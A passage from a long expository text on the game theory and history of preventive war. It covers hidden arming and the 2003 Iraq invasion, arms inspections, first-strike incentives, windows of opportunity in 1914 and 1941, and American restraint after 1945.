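Chadefaux's solution works only if each side can see what the other is building. A state that gives up a weapon in public may rebuild it in secret, and its opponent then has to act without knowing whether it has. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro modelled this situation in *Known Unknowns*, with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as the test case. They defended the model in a debate with David Lake in *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013).

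### Attacking without proof

In their model, the rising side first decides whether to pay for a new weapon. The declining side cannot see this decision but receives a signal, such as an intelligence report. If the rising side is arming, the signal might not reveal it. The declining side then either attacks or offers a settlement. The weapon adds no strength until the next period, so an attack can still stop it. In the earlier example of arming in rounds, by contrast, each round took effect before the declining side could respond.

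In a simplified version, the rising side can spend 2 to build the weapon, which would win it concessions worth 10 from the declining side. An attack would end the programme, but the declining side would lose 4 and the rising side 2.

If arming is fully visible, a rising side that armed would pay for the weapon, suffer the attack and end up 4 worse off. So it doesn't arm, and the declining side has no reason to attack. Debs and Monteiro find that peace holds in this case however large the potential power shift. If an attack would leave the declining side worse off than the shift would, it tolerates the weapon.

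Now suppose the declining side has only an even chance of detecting the programme. If it attacks only when it has proof, arming gains the rising side 10 half the time and loses it 2 the other half. That averages 4, or 2 after paying for the weapon, so the rising side is tempted to arm. But if the declining side expects this, it does better to attack without proof and lose 4 than to risk losing 10. And if it always attacks, the rising side has no reason to buy the weapon, so the attack achieves nothing.

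The only equilibrium leaves both sides guessing. The rising side arms with probability 0.57, and the declining side attacks half the time when it has found nothing. At that point there is a 0.4 chance that its opponent is arming, so waiting costs it 4 on average, the same as attacking. In 60 per cent of the attacks made without proof, the target was not arming. (No government tosses a coin over war. The probabilities are better read as what each side can't predict about the other.)

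Imperfect detection can be enough to keep the peace. In this example, if the declining side would detect the programme at least two thirds of the time, the rising side has no incentive to arm, even if the declining side waits for proof before attacking.

Debs and Monteiro find, surprisingly, that more effective preventive attacks are more likely to hit targets that were not arming. If the declining side can achieve the same result at a cost of 2 instead of 4, it becomes willing to attack when there is only a 0.2 chance that its opponent is arming. The rising side responds by arming less often, only a third of the time. But 80 per cent of the attacks made without proof are now mistakes, and the overall chance of a mistaken attack rises from 0.21 to 0.33. This happens because the stronger threat deters more arming, so a suspected opponent is less likely to be arming, while the declining side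 needs less suspicion to attack.

### The invasion of Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and tied the lifting of sanctions to its cooperation with inspectors. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of captured Iraqi records, Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons that year, along with the records that could have proved it. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before four days of American and British air strikes, and returned in late 2002. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no such weapons. But postwar investigators concluded that Saddam Hussein had planned to restart his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, so a promise not to arm would have been hard to believe.

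Debs and Monteiro argue that the United States attacked Iraq mainly to prevent a large and rapid power shift, since a nuclear-armed Iraq would have been almost immune to American force. War looked less harmful to the United States than that shift, given how easily it had won in 1991. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made the Bush administration more afraid of what Iraq might do with a bomb, including giving one to terrorists. They also reduced its trust in the intelligence agencies to spot threats in time. Both changes make an attack on suspicion more likely in the model.

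American intelligence agencies learned only after the Gulf War how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced, so a lack of evidence no longer reassured them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that the agencies' 2002 conclusion that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons rested almost entirely on presumption. The agencies expected to find little direct evidence because Iraq was skilled at concealment.

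The same reasoning helps explain why the United States did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme. North Korea could have done enormous damage to the United States and its allies with conventional weapons. Debs and Monteiro add that a North Korean bomb would have changed less, because American options were already limited.

### Lake's objections

Lake (2010) argued in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* that the Iraq War exposed the limits of rationalist explanations. He thought both governments had deluded themselves, and he called for a behavioral theory of war. In the 2013 debate, he welcomed the new model and agreed with much of its account of Iraq, but he doubted that it captured why bargaining failed.

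Lake questioned whether the Bush administration was uncertain at all. He argued that everyone in it was convinced that Iraq was developing banned weapons, so officials acted as though they had full information, even though the information was wrong. Debs and Monteiro replied that officials were not sure Iraq was arming, but could not rule it out or be confident of catching a later attempt in time. In their model, a moderate suspicion can be enough for an attack when the attacker expects small losses, but the suspicion must be a reasonable response to the evidence. Debs and Monteiro concede that the administration demanded exceptionally strong proof that Iraq had disarmed, and they say their theory cannot explain why officials saw an Iraqi bomb as such a great danger.

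Lake also asked why Saddam didn't prove his innocence when war was almost certain. He argued that Saddam wanted Iran and Iraq's Shia majority to believe he might still have the weapons. Debs and Monteiro replied that Saddam had been addressing several audiences for more than a decade, so this could not explain why war came in 2003. The captured records have since weakened Lake's explanation further. *Sanctions with Inspectors* reports no new evidence of such a bluff and finds instead that Iraqi officials feared more punishment if they admitted what they had done.

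Lake's objection about the costs of the war is the hardest to answer. An attack on suspicion makes sense only if its costs are low and it removes the threat. Lake pointed out that the administration measured success by Saddam's removal and ignored the cost of governing Iraq afterwards, perhaps deliberately, because an honest estimate would have lost it public support. Debs and Monteiro do not address this in their reply. Their model can include a mistaken estimate of the costs but can't explain why a government would make one.

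Scholars disagree about whether fear of Iraqi weapons was the main motive for the invasion. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) divides them into a security school, which thinks it was, and a hegemony school, which thinks the United States mainly wanted to preserve and extend its dominance. Some of President Bush's remarks are hard to reconcile with Debs and Monteiro's argument. In April 2002 he told an interviewer he had made up his mind that Saddam had to go, and in March 2003 he said privately that American troops would go in even if Saddam left. If he meant this, no inspection could have prevented the war.

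### A promise not to punish

In the simplified model, a side that doesn't arm has some chance of being left alone, but Saddam and his advisers came to believe that Iraq had no such chance. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. *Sanctions with Inspectors* therefore attributes a commitment problem to the United States, which could not credibly promise to stop punishing Iraq if it complied.

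Disclosure could also make things worse. When Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil defected in August 1995, Iraq handed over a large collection of hidden documents. Western governments took the revelations as proof of how well Iraq could deceive them. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes Iraq as trapped, because both further revelations and continued denial made it unlikely that sanctions would be lifted.

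Saddam may also have underestimated the punishment. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, models a declining side that can use limited strikes as well as war, and a rising side that doesn't know how effective those strikes would be. Being good at limited strikes can backfire, because the rising side takes more risks when it expects bombing instead of invasion. Schram suggests that the 1998 air strikes had this effect on Saddam. Earlier that year, shortly before a break with the inspectors, Saddam had told his advisers that bombing was likely but a full-scale war was not. The explanation fits the last weeks before the invasion less well, because by February 2003 Iraqi officials were telling the chief UN inspector that war was inevitable.

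### Why an innocent side may refuse inspection

Debs and Monteiro think inspectors could not have proved that Iraq had no weapons programme, but Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors with permanent access to every possible site could have done so at a small fraction of the cost of war. After the invasion, an American-led team did establish that the weapons were gone, but it worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen. Saddam could hardly have allowed the same access while trying to stay in power.

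Coe and Vaynman's model explains his difficulty. An arms deal has to meet a transparency requirement, which means that the declining side must be likely enough to detect cheating. Let λ be the chance that one period of secret investment produces the weapon, and τ the chance of detecting an investment that has not yet succeeded. The investment costs k, the weapon would gain the rising side g compared with being caught and punished, and the deal saves the two sides S in total. If monitoring gives neither side a military advantage, a deal can hold when

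δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλg − k.

The left side is the most the rising side can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its temptation to cheat. With δ = 0.9, S = 1, g = 5 and k = 0.1, τ must be at least 0.32 if the chance of quick success is one in ten. Doubling that chance alone raises the minimum to 0.86. A country with experienced weapons scientists, as Iraq had, therefore needs much closer monitoring.

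The deal must also keep the rising side secure. Inspectors looking for weapons may learn other things that would help the declining side win a war, and the declining side cannot commit to ignoring what they learn. If inspection reveals too much, the declining side would rather attack than keep the deal. No deal is possible when detecting cheating requires more access than the rising side can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman show that without this conflict between detection and security, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. Debs and Monteiro trace war to hidden arming, but in Coe and Vaynman's account, arming stays hidden because of another commitment problem.

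In Iraq, the conflict between the two requirements was severe. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The agency that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved sites connected with his security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that fear for the regime's safety might also explain it.

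Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would otherwise have accepted the most intrusive inspections and the war would not have happened. The claim about inspections is more convincing than the one about the war, given Bush's remarks about removing Saddam in any case.

The same conflict shaped arms control between democracies. In the early 1930s, the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because Britain's stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which it could accept only while other countries didn't know. British ministers feared that if France learned of the shortage, it would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The naval treaties of the period avoided the problem because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them under construction. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and the powers never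 agreed on limits for air forces.

Inspections became acceptable to the United States and the Soviet Union when they revealed less about permitted weapons. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections either. For the treaty the two countries later concluded, American officials devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

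## What the rising side does when it expects an attack

In the worked example, war leaves the rising side with 2.4, while a peace that only just satisfied its opponent would leave it with 4.4. The rising side therefore has good reason to act if it expects an attack. It can concede more, slow its own growth, hurry through the dangerous period, hide what it is doing, build a deterrent or strike first.

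### Choices short of attack

Concessions prevent an attack when the shift in power is small. If the rising side's chance of winning will increase only from 0.3 to 0.35, it can hand over 0.92 of the first pie, set the terms from then on and still end up with 4.4. If the shift is larger, even the whole first pie may be too little, and the rising side has to try something else, such as limiting its own growth.

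The rising side gains by hurrying if it is likely enough to finish before its opponent can react. Suppose it tries to raise its chance of winning a war from 0.3 to 0.7 in one step, before the two sides divide the first pie. If it succeeds, it can demand terms worth 7.6. If the opponent notices in time and attacks at the old odds, the rising side gets 2.4. Limiting its growth to 0.35 would bring a safe 4.4, so hurrying is better only if its chance of finishing in time is above about 0.38. A fast rise that still leaves the opponent time to attack is worse than a slow one, which the declining side may tolerate.

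Concealment helps the rising side only as long as its opponent suspects nothing, and it can leave the rising side worse off. In the earlier example of hidden arming, the rising side loses 1 on average whether it arms or not, because its opponent often attacks on suspicion. It would lose nothing if its opponent could see everything, and would lose 1.6 on average if its opponent could detect nothing.

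A deterrent makes war more destructive, even if it doesn't change who would win. In the worked example, war destroys a fifth of every pie and the declining side attacks. If war destroyed a quarter, the declining side would barely prefer to wait, provided it received everything the two sides saved by staying at peace. If the rising side kept those savings, war would have to destroy more than three quarters to make the declining side wait. The rising side also needs to finish the deterrent in time, since a half-built one gives the declining side another reason to attack soon.

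### When striking first pays

With the numbers used so far, the rising side gains nothing by attacking first, because it wins with probability 0.3 whoever starts the war. If striking first raised that probability to 0.45, an attack would be worth 3.6 to it. If peace is worth 4.4 and being attacked is worth 2.4, the rising side does better to strike first when it thinks an attack is more than 40 per cent likely. The declining side can make the same kind of calculation.

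Fearon illustrates this problem with two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In many games, repeated dealings help people cooperate because a victim can retaliate in the next round. Fearon points out that repetition doesn't help the gunslingers, because a victim may be dead and so unable to retaliate.

The commitment problem arises only if attacking improves a side's chance of winning. If attacking merely reduces the attacker's losses in the war, the range of acceptable settlements narrows but the problem does not arise. If new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, states that care most about survival may become more cautious.

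Powell gives an exact condition. Let f be the amount by which striking first raises a side's chance of winning, and suppose that suffering the first strike lowers it by the same amount. One side wins with probability p + f if it attacks and p − f if its opponent does. It will leave a settlement alone only if its share is at least (p + f)(1 − d), and its opponent will do so only if it has at least (1 − p + f)(1 − d). These two claims add up to more than the whole pie when

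2f(1 − d) > d.

With two equal sides and d = 0.2, a first strike that lifts a side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.65 is worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 to that side. Together the two sides would need 1.04, so no division of 1 can satisfy both. If striking first lifts the chance only to 0.6, each strike is worth 0.48, the two sides need only 0.96, and peace is possible. Peace becomes impossible when the chance rises above 0.625. Whether the two sides can both be satisfied does not depend on the balance of strength, p, so a large first-strike advantage is as dangerous between unequal sides as between equal ones.

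Powell shows that this is another case of a power shift. A side that makes an offer when it could have attacked lets its opponent strike first. In the first version of the example, the chance of winning for the side making the offer drops from 0.65 to 0.35 in a single move. This 0.3 drop is larger than the 0.25 shift that made war certain between very patient sides when one of them was growing stronger.

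The milder case fits Fearon's view that first-strike advantages mostly make other causes of war worse. When each side's first strike is worth 0.48, a settlement will hold only if it gives each side between 0.48 and 0.52, compared with 0.40 to 0.60 if surprise brought no advantage. A small misjudgement of the opponent's strength can then lead to war. In July 1914, leaders worried about military first-strike advantages only late in the crisis, and they also saw serious political disadvantages in attacking first. But Fearon suggests that belief in such advantages meant a few costly signals of resolve were enough to commit both sides to war.

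### Fear of the other side's fear

Two sides might also attack because each fears that the other will attack out of fear. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether this could happen to rational players. He imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

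Fearon cites Schelling for the idea that this spiral can be rational, but in Schelling's first model fear does not build up gradually. In the version he included in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980), peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and falling victim to a surprise −0.5. Each side also has some chance of attacking by mistake or irrationally, and both know these chances. If the chance is 0.2 on each side, both hold back. If it is above 0.5 on even one side, the other does better to attack, and since both can see this, both attack at once. Fear of the other side's fear adds nothing unless the chance of a mistaken or irrational attack is already high enough to make one side attack.

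Schelling could restore the spiral by assuming nervous players, whose fear made them more likely to shoot without deciding to. He found that warning systems could produce a similar spiral between rational governments. A government that becomes more afraid of a surprise attack will accept weaker evidence that one has begun, and is then more likely to mistake seagulls for bombers and launch its own planes. This gives its opponent more to fear, and the opponent may lower its own standard of evidence. Both would be safer if they could agree to react less quickly, but neither can check what evidence the other will demand in an emergency.

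A side may therefore gain by visibly weakening its own ability to attack by surprise, or by paying to improve its opponent's warning system. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. This is useful to a rising side whose opponent fears a sudden attack, but much less so if the opponent fears the terms it will have to accept in ten years.

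In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) studied crises in which even a successful first strike would bring terrible retaliation. He identified four general conditions that make such a crisis completely stable, even though striking first is better than striking second. Fearon took this to mean that Schelling's spiral does not arise between rational adversaries. In *Stability and the lack of control* (Powell 2009), the chance of a general nuclear exchange is zero in a large class of games between two superpowers. With more superpowers, the chance is also zero if the probability of war at which each would strike first is high enough, which means above two thirds for three powers and above three quarters for four.

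The spiral is harder to dismiss if the two sides see their situation slightly differently. In the model of Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, both sides choose between peace and attack in every period. If they know exactly what peace is worth, it can last whenever it is worth at least as much as a successful surprise attack. The harm that a surprise attack does to its victim doesn't matter, because neither side expects one. But if each side has its own slightly inaccurate estimate, it has to consider that the other may have seen a worse one. For equal sides, peace can then last only if

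V − F > W − S,

where V is the value of lasting peace, F of a successful surprise attack, W of a simultaneous attack and S of falling victim to a surprise. With Schelling's numbers, both sides of the inequality are 0.5, so peace is exactly on the borderline. If falling victim were worth −0.6, very small differences between the two estimates would be enough to cause immediate conflict.

More weapons make a surprise attack less profitable, but they also make it more dangerous to be the victim of one, which complicates the case for building a deterrent. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that extremely destructive weapons, like nuclear bombs, will typically deter, while less destructive ones, like semi-automatic guns, may make war more likely. They also find that unequal strength can help keep the peace if the weaker side has enough weapons to discourage the stronger one, because the stronger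 side then has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker side has little to gain by launching one. Their model keeps the stocks of weapons fixed, but it suggests that a rising side may have to pass through a dangerous stage before its deterrent is effective.

Talks may help even if nobody can enforce what the two sides say. Baliga and Sjostrom (2001), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, examine two states that would each prefer not to arm. If each sees even a tiny chance that the other will arm whatever happens, mutual fear can make an arms race certain. But if that chance is small enough, non-binding talks beforehand can bring the probability of a race close to zero. The result concerns buying weapons, and talks may help less when either side could win outright by a surprise attack.

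### Rising states that did not wait

In the basic models, a rising side starts a war only to forestall its opponent, because it will get better terms by waiting. But Fearon notes that when there is private information, a rising state may also fight to prove it is stronger than others realise.

*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) offers another explanation, which does not depend on private information. In its model, the stronger state controls access to things the weaker one needs for growth, such as raw materials, markets or credit. The stronger state can use this control to take part of what the weaker state produces, and it cannot credibly promise not to. The weaker state expects to lose much of the return on its investments, so it invests too little. Economists call this a hold-up problem. It makes peace inefficient too, a possibility that the standard models exclude by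 fixing in advance the amount to be divided.

Suppose an investment of I produces 2√I. A state that kept everything it produced would invest 1, produce 2 and gain 1. In the model, the weaker state keeps a share of each extra unit equal to its chance of winning a war. If that chance is 0.3, it invests only 0.09 and produces 0.6, so the two states together gain 0.51, which is 0.49 less than they could. War would end this loss whichever side won, because the victor would keep everything it produced. In the two-period version, with δ = 0.9, the states fight if war costs them less than about 0.23 per period between them. If the weaker state's later chance of winning were 0.6, it would invest more, and they would fight only if war cost them less than about 0.08.

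In this model, growing strength makes war less likely because it protects the weaker state from exploitation. But a state may attack just before its strength increases if it will still be too weak afterwards to get tolerable terms. The stronger state may also give the weaker one a reason to fight by restricting its economic growth, for fear that this growth will become military power.

Monteiro and Debs apply this to Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. Japan's economy had grown from 15 per cent of America's in 1929 to 23 per cent in 1940, but it depended on imported raw materials, including American oil. Japan had been conquering territory in East Asia to secure its own supplies, and the United States opposed this. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Japan's leaders decided to advance into Southeast Asia, even if it risked war with Britain and the United States.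 The advance began on 24 July, and the next day the United States stopped all oil sales to Japan. American leaders feared that greater Japanese access to resources would endanger the Soviet Union and help Germany and Japan dominate Eurasia. After months of negotiations, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

Some scholars blame Japan's attack on excessive optimism in Tokyo. Others think Japan fought because peace meant decline, which would make it a declining power when it attacked, despite its growth since 1929. Monteiro and Debs consider this second explanation incomplete, since the weakness that left Japan dependent on American oil also made it likely to lose a war. Their model explains how peace could still look worse than a war Japan would probably lose. The model does not settle whether Japan attacked as a rising or a declining power, because the embargo had changed what Japanese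 leaders could expect from peace. Monteiro and Debs present economic motives as only one of several causes of the war.

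## Windows of opportunity and the timing of an attack

Japan attacked in 1941 partly because its leaders thought their chances would only get worse. Scholars use the term "window" for a period in which a side can act with better prospects than it will have later. In *Causes of War*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguishes windows of opportunity, when a chance to attack is fading, from windows of vulnerability, when a state is becoming harder to defend. A state that expects to fall from dominance to helplessness faces both at once. Windows that come from unequal economic growth or a long arms programme can last for years, while those that come from one army mobilising faster than another can last only weeks.

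Van Evera's theory includes the commitment problem, but he adds that windows of opportunity disrupt negotiations and that leaders often see windows that do not exist.

### Haste and secrecy

A side that is losing strength wants a quick settlement or a quick war, and haste can end talks just as they start to work. In 1755, Britain and France were in dispute over the Ohio Valley, largely because of false intelligence. French leaders were beginning to discover the error, but they feared war and hurried troops to North America before the stronger British navy could close the Atlantic. The troops sailed on warships stripped of their guns, and Britain attacked while it had the chance. In 1939, Stalin wanted bases in Finland before Germany turned east. He attacked soon after talks began, before the Finns had realised that refusing him meant war.

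In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, American policymakers had time to think. When the crisis began on 16 October, most of them favoured bombing the Soviet missiles. They did not work out the idea of a naval quarantine until 19 October, and they took another week to see that a pledge not to invade Cuba might help end the crisis.

Rising states can damage diplomacy for a different reason. They have an incentive to hide their grievances while they are weak, because airing them may provoke a preventive attack. Hitler spoke constantly of peace in 1933, when Britain and France were still much stronger than Germany. His propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, later said that France should have attacked in those years. But Van Evera argues that this concealment also misled Germany. The United States recognised the danger late, so German leaders had little warning that they would end up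 fighting the Americans.

The two sides in 1755 and in 1939 might have found an acceptable deal if they had kept talking, unlike the fully informed sides in Fearon's model. Some wars that seem to have been caused purely by commitment problems may therefore have been caused partly by poor information, which a deadline made harder to correct.

### Reasons to wait

Levy proposed in 1987 that the preventive motive is stronger when a state expects to decline further and faster, when it has a good chance of winning now, and when delay would harm it more. All of these depend on forecasts, and forecasts of national power are often wrong. A rival's economy may falter, or the declining state may find allies or rebuild its forces.

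Such doubts give a declining state a stronger reason to wait if it expects to keep its bargaining power than if it expects to have terms dictated to it. In the worked example, attacking now is worth 5.6 to the declining side. If that side will set the later terms, waiting is worth at most 4.96 if the rising side's chance of winning goes up from 0.3 to 0.7, and up to 7.84 if the rise never happens. Suppose neither side will know until next period whether the rise will happen. The declining side should then attack only if it is more than about 78 per cent sure of the rise. But if the rising side will set the later terms, waiting is worth only 3.16 with the rise and at most 6.04 without it, and the declining side should attack if it sees even a 16 per cent chance of a rise.

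A change in the number of troops or weapons may also matter less than it seems. Suppose a state goes from having twice its rival's forces to having half as many. If an attacker needs less than a two-to-one advantage to conquer a defender, the state could conquer its rival before the change, and its rival could conquer it afterwards. If an attacker needs three to one, neither could conquer the other before or after the change. Van Evera thinks leaders usually overestimate how easy conquest is, and so imagine windows where none exist. In his lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, he writes that real windows are rare, though people often perceive them.

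As evidence, he points out that many preventive wars, perhaps most, ended in disaster for the attacker. He counts Japan's war of 1904 and Israel's of 1967 among the successes, and Germany's of 1914 and Japan's of 1941 among the failures. Bismarck likened preventive war to committing suicide for fear of death. But a bad result does not show that attacking was a mistake, because a state may sensibly accept poor odds now if it expects worse odds later. And nobody can observe what would have happened if it had waited.

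### Germany and Russia in 1914

In the summer of 1914, Germany faced a possible war against Russia and France together. Its army could mobilise about a month faster than Russia's, and German planners hoped to defeat France in that time. But Russia was enlarging its army under a programme due to finish in 1917, and building railways that would bring its troops to the German border sooner. If the programme succeeded, Germany would lose the head start its war plan depended on.

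After a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austrian throne in June 1914, Germany encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia, even though Russia supported Serbia. The chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, said during the crisis that Germany would never again have such a good opportunity, because the French and Russian armies had not finished expanding. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, thought that if war had to come, it was better now than in a year or two. In Van Evera's reading, Bethmann-Hollweg thought the window was large enough to justify risking a war with Russia and France to crush Serbia, but not large enough to justify choosing such a war.

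Some Germans also saw the crisis as a test of Russia's intentions. They reasoned that if Russia was willing to fight over Serbia, it would have fought Germany later anyway, and Germany was better off learning this early. This was a poor test, because Russia might have fought for Serbia in 1914 without ever planning to attack Germany.

The window also affected Russia, the rising side. Russian generals knew that some Germans wanted a war before 1917 and feared being caught unprepared. Russia began preparing to mobilise on 25 July. Bethmann-Hollweg belatedly tried to restrain Austria-Hungary on 29 and 30 July, but gave up when his generals, alarmed by the Russian preparations, insisted that Germany had no time left. German plans required a surprise attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège on the third day of mobilisation, so for Germany mobilising meant war. Russian leaders did not know this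 when they began their preparations. Van Evera thinks the crisis could easily have ended peacefully if the powers had not believed that moving first gave them an advantage. On this account, fear of decline over several years led Germany to start the crisis, and a race to mobilise within days turned it into a war.

Historians still disagree about what German leaders wanted. In the 1960s, Fritz Fischer argued that they were pursuing world power and were ready to go to war for it. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility among several governments, all of which took reckless risks. In early 1918, Bethmann-Hollweg said the war had been preventive in a certain sense, and recalled the army's warning that Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later. But by then he had good reason to present the war as defensive. Moltke made his statement during the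 crisis, but he was pressing for war at the time.

These statements are strong evidence that German leaders feared decline, but weaker evidence of a commitment problem, because they do not show that anyone in Berlin considered what Russia might promise and concluded that it would break its word. Fear of decline alone also does not easily explain why Germany did not attack in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in revolution. Russia's strength also proved less certain than Moltke assumed. The tsar's government collapsed in 1917, the year the army programme was due to finish, though the war was a major cause of the collapse.

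### The United States and the Soviet Union, 1945–1954

Lebow's *Windows of opportunity* (1984) asks in its subtitle whether states jump through such windows. The United States had an exceptional window for several years after 1945 and did not use it. The United States alone had nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and it kept a large lead for some years afterward.

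American officials did discuss attacking. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) shows that military planners saw the atomic bomb more as a way to win a war than as a way to deter one. They saw no complete defence against bombers, so destroying the enemy's bombers on the ground seemed logical. In 1947, a board that had evaluated atomic tests at Bikini Atoll reported that offensive action would be the only generally effective defence. The board wanted the United States to redefine aggression so that it could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent the report to President Truman and marked these passages for his attention because they regarded the decision as political.

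Much of this planning was closer to preemption, since it concerned an enemy that was already preparing to attack. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, went further and argued that an enemy commits an act of war merely by building a force intended to destroy the United States. After he recommended a preventive war in a 1950 interview, the head of the air force removed him from his post. Shortly before, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, had said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace. According to Time's *Background For War*, ordinary Americans kept discussing preventive war after Truman had silenced his officials.

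The window was also less favorable than the nuclear monopoly suggests because, in Levy's terms, the odds in an immediate war were not good enough. Early studies concluded that the Soviet army could easily overrun much of Western Europe. A 1949 report for the Joint Chiefs estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but might strengthen the population's will to fight.

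After the Korean War broke out, the United States raised its military spending from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954. Van Evera, drawing on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, finds that American policy changed with the military balance. In 1950 and 1951, when officials thought the country was weak but growing stronger, they wanted to avoid a general war. The secretary of state, Dean Acheson, opposed a general advance into North Korea in February 1951 because the country was not ready for one. From 1952, the government planned for the first time to fight a general war if the Soviet Union attacked Berlin. Soviet policy became more cautious over the same years. In June 1954, the Joint Chiefs argued for pressing American demands while the United States still had nuclear superiority.

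During this period, in September 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the endless expense of deterrence. Van Evera takes the letter as a sign that Eisenhower briefly considered a preventive war, but the passage is conditional. Dulles had proposed a spectacular effort to relax tensions with the Soviet Union. Eisenhower replied that if Soviet leaders refused any honest attempt at international control of nuclear weapons, the United States would have to assume they meant to use them. It would then need to be able to strike back instantly for as long as the contest lasted. He raised the possibility of starting a war only if that need continued indefinitely.

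Eisenhower's administration responded with a strategy that made waiting cheaper, because it relied more on nuclear weapons and less on large armies, which cost far more. One of the groups advising him that summer had argued for pushing back Soviet power even at a substantial risk of general war. Eisenhower wrote in his notes that global war as a defence of freedom was almost a contradiction in terms. He objected to a State Department draft that would have ruled out aggressive military action against the Soviet bloc, but most historians think he rejected preventive war.

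Van Evera attributes the restraint partly to the limited size of the window. American leaders expected their superiority to give way to equality, not inferiority, so they did not fear for the country's independence. They also expected a war to bring heavy losses and allies to disapprove, and Soviet policy softened after Stalin died in 1953, which made a later war seem less likely. Gentile puts more weight on the American ideal of never striking first and on doubts about what would justify an attack.

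Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) offers a more general explanation, arguing that declining authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war but that no democracy has ever started one against a rising challenger. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 is an awkward case for this claim, although Schweller's argument is about dominant powers in decline. *Historical Trends on Preemption* cautions that people prefer not to remember when democracies planned to start wars. Trachtenberg similarly argues, according to the diplomatic history review forum H-Diplo/ISSF, that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger in the Cold War than many scholars have believed. A single case cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the military risks, the allies and the moral objections all favoured waiting.

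### Powers that have passed their peak

Germany in the 1930s was a rising power whose leaders expected it to decline soon. In 1933, it spent about half as much on arms as Britain and France combined, but by 1937 and 1938 it was spending about twice as much as they were. Britain and France had more industry, however, with 17 per cent of world manufacturing in 1929 to Germany's 11 per cent, so Germany would lose its lead once they rearmed fully. Hitler told his generals in August 1939 that conditions would be less favourable in two or three years.

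Hitler's ideology called for conquest in the east, yet in 1940 he attacked France and the Low Countries. Van Evera concludes that windows explain the order of his wars better than ideology does. They explain less well why he wanted war at all. Hitler feared that France would attack while he was fighting the Soviet Union, but he would have had much less to fear if he had not planned that war. He was also trying to persuade reluctant generals, so his talk of a closing window is less reliable evidence of his motives.

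The political scientist Michael Beckley generalizes this pattern in *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), arguing that a rising power is most dangerous when its rapid growth gives way to a long slowdown. Growth has given it greater ambitions and the means to pursue them, and the slowdown makes its leaders fear that they will soon lose the chance. Beckley applies the argument to China. The argument fits the bargaining models in one respect, because a state that has reached its peak is about to decline relative to its rivals. Such a state may also still be demanding the larger share that its new strength would justify.

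The historical cases fit this argument less neatly. Germany's economy was still growing in 1914, and its leaders worried more about Russia's growth than about a slowdown of their own. Japan's window in 1941 was closing largely because of the American oil embargo and naval build-up. A slowdown can also leave a government with less money for weapons and more trouble at home, which may make it more cautious. A peak is much easier to identify afterwards than at the time, so leaders who believe their country has peaked may be making the kind of mistaken forecast that Van Evera describes. If Beckley is right, however, trying to contain a rival by slowing its growth may bring forward the attack that containment was meant to prevent.

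## The Thucydides Trap and the dispute over its cases

The Athenian historian Thucydides attributed the war between Athens and Sparta, which began in 431 BC, to the growth of Athenian power and the alarm it caused in Sparta. In a well-known English translation, he wrote that these "made war inevitable". The political scientist Graham Allison built an account of great-power war around that sentence and called it the Thucydides Trap.

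### Athens and Sparta

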